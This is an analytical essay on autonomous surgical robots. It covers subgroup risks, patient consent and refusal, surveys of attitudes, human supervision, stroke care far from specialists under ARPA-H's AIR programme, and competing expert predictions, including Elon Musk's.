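The robot causes six fewer injuries overall but three more among patients with severe inflammation. A hospital that sent those patients to human surgeons and everyone else to the robot would have 21 injuries, fewer than if either treated every patient.

A trial could easily miss the difference. With 15,700 patients in each arm, about 1,570 in each would have severe inflammation. Of those, surgeons would injure about 19 in their arm and the robot about 24 in its arm, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

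The hospital also needs to recognise the difficult patients in advance. If no test could identify them, each patient's estimated risk would be 0.24% with the robot and 0.3% with a surgeon, so everyone would have reason to choose the robot. If a scan could detect severe inflammation, patients who had it would have reason to choose a surgeon. But surgeons would then do only a tenth of the operations, all of them hard. If lack of practice raised their injury rate from 1.2% to 1.5%, sorting the patients would no longer help anyone.

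The group that does worse could also differ from other patients in ethnicity, sex or build. Khanna and colleagues warn that unbalanced training data could make results worse for some groups and widen existing health inequalities. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026), an announcement from the journal *Frontiers in Science*, adds that research and industry are concentrated in rich countries, so patients elsewhere may be the least represented. Human surgeons' results can also differ between groups, and engineers may find a robot's weaknesses easier to measure and correct than a surgeon's. But they have to check the results for each group, because an overall injury rate won't reveal those weaknesses.

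### Patients who want a surgeon

Few would deny that hospitals should offer patients the safer option, but patients may refuse it. *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Participants thought patients should be able to opt out of having a robot do parts of an operation by itself. They imagined that some would do so for religious reasons or because they distrusted new technology.

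A right to refuse the robot does not guarantee patients a good human surgeon. If 5% of patients refused at a hospital that removes 200 gallbladders a year, its surgeons would do only ten of these operations by hand each year. With so little practice, they might operate less well than they do today. The hospital could reduce this problem by having one surgeon operate on both the patients who refuse and those for whom the robot performs poorly.

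Some people think patients are owed a person who answers to them. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (2024), a systematic review, describes an argument that surgeons must meet especially high standards because they harm patients to heal them, and patients surrender to this. On this view, the surgeon needs authority over the whole process. Jacobs, a surgeon who has also had major surgery, writes in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026) that he found the reassurance of talking to his own surgeon before and after the operation "irreplaceable".

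But a surgeon doesn't have to hold the instruments to examine the patient, recommend the operation, explain the robot's part in it, and face the family if it goes wrong. Patients already accept that trainees do some of the work while a named surgeon remains responsible. The objection is therefore a good reason to give every patient a named surgeon, but a weaker reason to make that surgeon control every movement. It is strongest against using a robot in a hospital with no surgeon. A named surgeon also can't fairly be held responsible for decisions she had no chance to check.

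A robot's technical skill doesn't show that it can decide whether to operate, either. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* separates three decisions: whether the patient needs surgery, which operation to do and how to approach it, and where to cut. A trial of gallbladder removal usually enrols patients after doctors have decided they need surgery, so the trial provides no evidence that the robot could make that decision.

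That decision could matter more as operations become safer and easier to get. If surgeons do 10,000 operations with an injury rate of 0.3%, they injure 30 patients. If a robot with a rate of 0.2% makes surgery so convenient that 15,000 people have it, it also injures 30. This is a great improvement if the extra 5,000 patients needed the operation, but if their gallstones would never have troubled them, ten of them have been seriously injured by surgery they didn't need. Khanna and colleagues want to apply a "Weizenbaum test" of usefulness to every autonomous robot, so that hospitals don't adopt one merely because it exists.

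### What consent would have to cover

Wu and colleagues asked participants which of 18 kinds of information they would need before deciding about a semi-autonomous robot. The table shows some of their answers, with examples of what a hospital might tell a gallbladder patient.

| Information | Participants who would need it | For a gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|
| How the team will use the robot | 98% | Which steps the robot does, and who approves each cut |
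| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% | Injury rates in similar patients, and a warning that unknown risks may remain |
| The team's experience | 86% | How many robotic operations and takeovers the team has done |
| Evidence that the robot works | 78% | Whether surgeons supervised the robot in the trial |
| Whether the patient's data will train the robot | 76% | What the robot records, and who receives it |
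| What the surgeon will do if the robot fails | 74% | Who will take over, and how recently that person has operated by hand |
| Alternatives | 74% | The results of the surgeon who would otherwise operate |
| How often this robot has done the operation | 70% | The record of the current software version |

Jacobs adds that patients must know who is accountable if something goes wrong. He also cites a study that linked companies' payments to surgeons with greater use of robotic surgery. Wu and colleagues' list did not include such payments, but a patient whose surgeon recommends a robot has good reason to want to know about them.

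Disclosure works only if patients understand it. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, more than two-thirds of respondents thought a robot could perform most or all of the surgery, although current spine robots mainly help with planning and guiding instruments. The question was ambiguous, since "perform" can mean physical help or independent decisions. But three of the 15 patients who had had surgery with a robot weren't sure whether the surgeon had used one. The paper recommends that surgeons explain each role and then ask patients to describe it back to them.

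An anaesthetised patient can't decide what to do about an unexpected finding, so consent has to cover some choices in advance. Patients may accept robotic control over some parts of an operation but not others. In the Vanderbilt study, 43% of participants (46% according to the abstract) were highly willing to have surgery in which the robot controlled the instruments, but only 14% were if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. A consent form could let the patient agree to robotic clipping and cutting but have the surgeon decide whether to remove more tissue than planned.

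### Surveys of patients and surgeons

Of the Vanderbilt participants, 56% were highly willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but all 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work. One would ride in an autonomous car but wanted a human to make the final decision in her operation. The participants may have been more favourable to the robots than most patients. The researchers had approached 572 people, paid each participant $50, and described some of the robots' benefits before questioning them.

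Larger surveys suggest more reluctance. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, reported in Becker's ASC Review's *59% of Americans don't want AI robots used during surgery*, 40% would want an AI-driven robot used in their own surgery and 59% would not. Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,221 US adults online for *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*. Respondents viewed autonomous surgery less favourably than robots that a surgeon controls or that only provide guidance. People who rated their own health as poor were more negative about autonomous surgery than healthier people, although they may be more likely to need an operation. Respondents answered in October 2020, before most of the recent work on learned policies.

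*Teach Me How to Learn* (2023) cites a survey in which 145 respondents (55%) were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery. It also reports that 88% "mistakenly" believed that partially autonomous surgery already existed, but this belief was arguably correct, since robots had been milling bone by themselves for decades.

None of these surveys shows how people would choose if a trial had proved the robot safer, but Wu and colleagues cite one that provides a hint. Of 727 members of the public, 72% believed that robot-assisted surgery had better outcomes, but 55% preferred conventional surgery. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% preferred conventional surgery despite believing that robot-assisted surgery had better outcomes. The survey concerned robots that surgeons control, so an autonomous one might put off even more people.

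Surgeons seem to want help from AI more than they want it to make decisions. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues surveyed 53 surgeons and trainees for *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (2026), and 86.8% thought AI assistance could improve performance during operations. Respondents rated software that recognises anatomy 4.57 out of 5 for usefulness, but guidance on decisions 3.51. The researchers began recruiting at a course on minimally invasive surgery, which may have attracted people who like new technology, and they did not ask whether a robot should act alone. In *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (2025), 20 of 55 surgeons chose AI navigation or guidance as the new robotic function they most wanted.

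### When supervision costs little

A robot that places clips more accurately than a surgeon can do so while the surgeon watches. In a hospital that already has surgeons, the robot could pause for approval before each clip and cut, which would add only a minute or two to the operation. The patient would get nearly all of the robot's accuracy and some protection against its mistakes. A trial of supervised robots would support only their supervised use.

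*The robotic PIANO*, a review of training and human factors in robotic surgery, notes that success at supervised laboratory tasks does not show that a robot can manage an operation or a patient. It recommends that every automated function have stated override rights and an accountable supervisor. A hospital could follow this advice and still use the best robot available.

Supervising an AI surgeon takes up a human surgeon's time, so a hospital with a long waiting list can't do many more operations than it could without the AI. Whether that justifies less supervision depends on how much patients suffer while they wait. For someone with occasional pain from gallstones, waiting a few more weeks may be unpleasant but safe.

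Requiring supervision can eliminate the benefit of a robot's better performance if no surgeon is close enough, or if waiting for one does more harm than letting the robot start. Supervision can also eliminate that benefit if surgeons often override the robot's correct decisions. Nobody has measured this in surgery, and a hospital could restrict overrides while keeping the surgeon present.

Supervision can also fall between an expert at the console and no surgeon at all. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* suggests that autonomous systems could support less experienced surgeons as well as operate in emergencies when no expert is immediately available. A general surgeon in a small hospital who isn't an expert in the robot's procedure might still make the robot safer because she can open an abdomen and stop a bleed.

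### Strokes far from a specialist

The access argument is strongest for strokes caused by a clot in a large brain artery. The most effective treatment is thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a thin tube through the blood vessels and removes the clot. According to ARPA-H, only about 12% of Americans who need a thrombectomy get one, and half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced centre. Every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs.

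At that rate, a two-hour delay for a transfer would add 468 days of disability for the patient. A robot at the local hospital could therefore be much worse than a specialist and still help. If a serious complication meant five years of disability, the robot could cause it in 25 more of every 100 patients than the specialist would, and patients would still be slightly better off on average. This calculation ignores deaths and assumes that the harm from delay grows steadily, but it shows that the case for access only requires the robot to do better than a late specialist or none.

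ARPA-H's programme of up to $175.3 million, Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR), funds two kinds of machine. Four teams are building robots to treat strokes from inside blood vessels:

- Siemens Healthineers is combining adapted commercial parts with X-ray imaging and software that learns to navigate.
- Philips is building a steerable, fluid-driven catheter and using imitation learning to control it.
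- Magnendo is using a robot-held magnet to steer a wire through the vessels.
- The University of California San Diego is developing a soft robot that grows forward through the vessels to the brain.

A fifth team, at the company Kitware, will build a simulator to test all four robots and will make its data and software public. Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, are developing microbots, tiny devices that work inside the body. Stanford's would break up and remove clots. Berkeley's would crawl through the sinuses to take tissue samples and through fluid-filled spaces in the brain to relieve pressure.

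The teams' funding depends on meeting milestones. After 24 months, they have to demonstrate autonomous functions on a laboratory bench or in a biological model. After 60 months, they have to demonstrate fully autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. Even if the teams met every milestone, the robots would still be untested in living patients.

A small hospital would need more than a robot to offer stroke treatment. Its staff would still have to diagnose the stroke, decide whether thrombectomy was suitable, and respond if the robot punctured an artery in the brain. The hospital would also have to pay for the robot, and Jacobs says current surgical robots often cost more than $1 million each, plus maintenance. At $1 million, the purchase price of a robot that treated 20 stroke patients a year for ten years would be $5,000 per patient. By ARPA-H's figures, avoiding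 a two-hour delay would save $120,000, but the savings might go to insurers and families rather than to the hospital that paid for the robot.

Hospitals can also bring in a distant specialist by teleoperation. Mondaq reports that the first transatlantic remote thrombectomy took place in November 2025 and that the UK government plans telesurgery networks from 2029. Jacobs describes a surgeon in London who removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) suggests that relatively cheap humanoid robots could extend robotic surgery to rural hospitals and disaster zones, though their use in patients is years away.

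Teleoperation helps if a country has enough specialists but they are in the wrong places. It needs a reliable connection, and it takes as much of the specialist's time as an ordinary operation. If there are too few specialists, only a more independent robot can let them treat more patients. A specialist might watch several such robots remotely and approve their plans, which would work over a slower connection than controlling every movement would require.

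New machines don't always go where patients most need them. Clinical Services Journal's *NHS robotic surgery rollout is a “postcode lottery”, warns RCS* describes large differences in English hospitals' access to surgical robots. Royal United Hospitals Bath spent more than £2 million in donations on the technology. Without public funding for poorer areas, autonomous robots could likewise end up mostly in hospitals that already have surgeons.

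### When the alternative is no operation

Suppose 20% of patients with an emergency condition die without surgery, 5% die when a robot operates and 2% die when a specialist operates. If robots had to match specialists before they could operate, 200 of every 1,000 patients who can't reach a specialist would die, instead of 50. The rule would be hard to defend in their case.

The comparison must still use the robot's death rate when no surgeon can take over. If the 5% came from hospitals where surgeons took over whenever the robot got stuck, the rate would be higher in places without them. For example, if surgeons had rescued another 5% of patients, the robot's death rate without them could be as high as 10%. That is still half the rate without surgery, but somebody would have to establish it before sending the robot to such places. The evidence should be as strong as it would be elsewhere,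 even if the robot doesn't have to perform as well.

Patients with no alternative are also easy to exploit. A company could collect data on its robot's early mistakes in poor regions and sell the improved version in rich ones. A government could use the robot as an excuse not to train surgeons, turning an emergency measure into permanent second-class care. These risks are good reasons to insist on follow-up care and continued training of surgeons, but weaker reasons to refuse treatment to somebody who will soon die without it.

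Planned operations are different. One of Wu and colleagues' participants had travelled four hours for surgery and liked the idea of having it in her own town. Since she could get surgery by travelling, choosing a less skilled robot nearby would have meant accepting extra risk for convenience. Some patients might reasonably accept a small extra risk, particularly if they can't afford the journey or the time off work. But the hospital should tell them about the surgeon they could travel to, and a health service should consider paying for the trip.

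### What researchers, surgeons and Elon Musk expect

Schmidgall, Opfermann and colleagues (2025) are among the more optimistic researchers. In the abstract of *Will your next surgeon be a robot?*, they write that surgical results are limited by surgeons' availability, skill and day-to-day performance, and that current trends could produce autonomous robots that outperform today's teleoperated ones. All four authors helped build STAR or SRT-H. But one of them, Axel Krieger, has said that such robots are meant to work beside surgeons, according to Rivero-Moreno and colleagues.

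Khanna and colleagues do not expect robots to replace surgeons in the foreseeable future. They cite Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people have practical knowledge they can't put into words, and doubt that AI can reproduce it. This objection is stronger against programmed robots than against robots trained by imitation, which copy what surgeons do without anyone having to explain it. But these robots can copy only what surgeons did in the situations covered by the training data, and a surgeon's unspoken knowledge is most useful in situations that nobody recorded.

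Most other researchers and surgical bodies also want surgeons to stay in charge:

- Prokar Dasgupta, a urological surgeon and one of Khanna's co-authors, led the *Frontiers in Science* article, which calls for surgeons to remain the chief decision-makers.
- *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) summarises two responses to that article. The engineer Russell Taylor wants models of each patient's anatomy to keep robots within protective boundaries. Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi want surgeons to keep developing the judgement needed to oversee autonomous systems.
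- Pierre Dupont, a Harvard professor who expects autonomous robots that learn as they work, thinks they will add to clinicians' skills and bring advanced care to more places, according to Harvard Gazette's *Dr Robot will see you now* (2025).
- The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons hosted a demonstration in which a surgeon in Australia briefly operated on a patient in India. LiveNews.co.nz's *Live cross-continent robotic surgery at Royal Australasian College of Surgeons* (2026) reports that such technologies are intended to complement existing surgery and that local teams remain central.
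- The Royal College of Surgeons of England has concentrated on the surgeons who use robots. RCS England's *New guidance demands robust training and governance as robotic surgery rolls out* (2025) urges hospitals to train and oversee them better.

These statements leave open what would happen if a robot proved better. People who want surgeons in charge because today's robots are less capable should change their minds if the robots improve, but people who think patients are owed a human decision-maker need not. Surgeons and robot builders also have a professional interest in the answer, which is another reason to ask them what evidence would change their minds.

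Jacobs and Khanna's team disagree about how autonomous surgical robots already are. Jacobs writes that robotic surgery has reached Level 4, in an article that appeared in the American College of Surgeons' bulletin but gives only his own views. Khanna and colleagues, citing a review by Lee and colleagues, report no Level 4 robot in clinical use. Jacobs mentions a robot that performed a cholecystectomy autonomously in 2025. If he means SRT-H, that robot clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of gallbladders removed from pigs, which is far from a Level 4 operation on a patient.

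In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be better than the best surgeons in three years. He added that Optimus robots that were great surgeons would probably outnumber all the surgeons on Earth. The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* notes that his earlier dates for Optimus had slipped. He first suggested that production models could be available in 2023, and later gave 2026 as the target for selling them.

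Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that the claim was "not credible". He argued that human bodies vary too much for robots to be programmed accurately and that comparing outcomes would take years. The first objection is weaker for robots that learn from examples, but the second is hard to answer because even a capable robot would need a trial with thousands of patients.

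Some surgical robots already mill bone or remove prostate tissue by themselves. A surgeon's reply in Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* therefore goes too far in the other direction by claiming that a trained surgeon wholly operates every robot used in surgery today.

Musk also agreed that going to medical school was "pointless", according to The Zambian Observer's *Elon Musk says going to medical school is now pointless*. An American who started medical school in 2026 would normally finish training as a general surgeon in 2035 at the earliest. If enough students took his advice and the robots were late, the surgeon shortage he complains about would get worse, and fewer people would be able to supervise the robots when they arrived.
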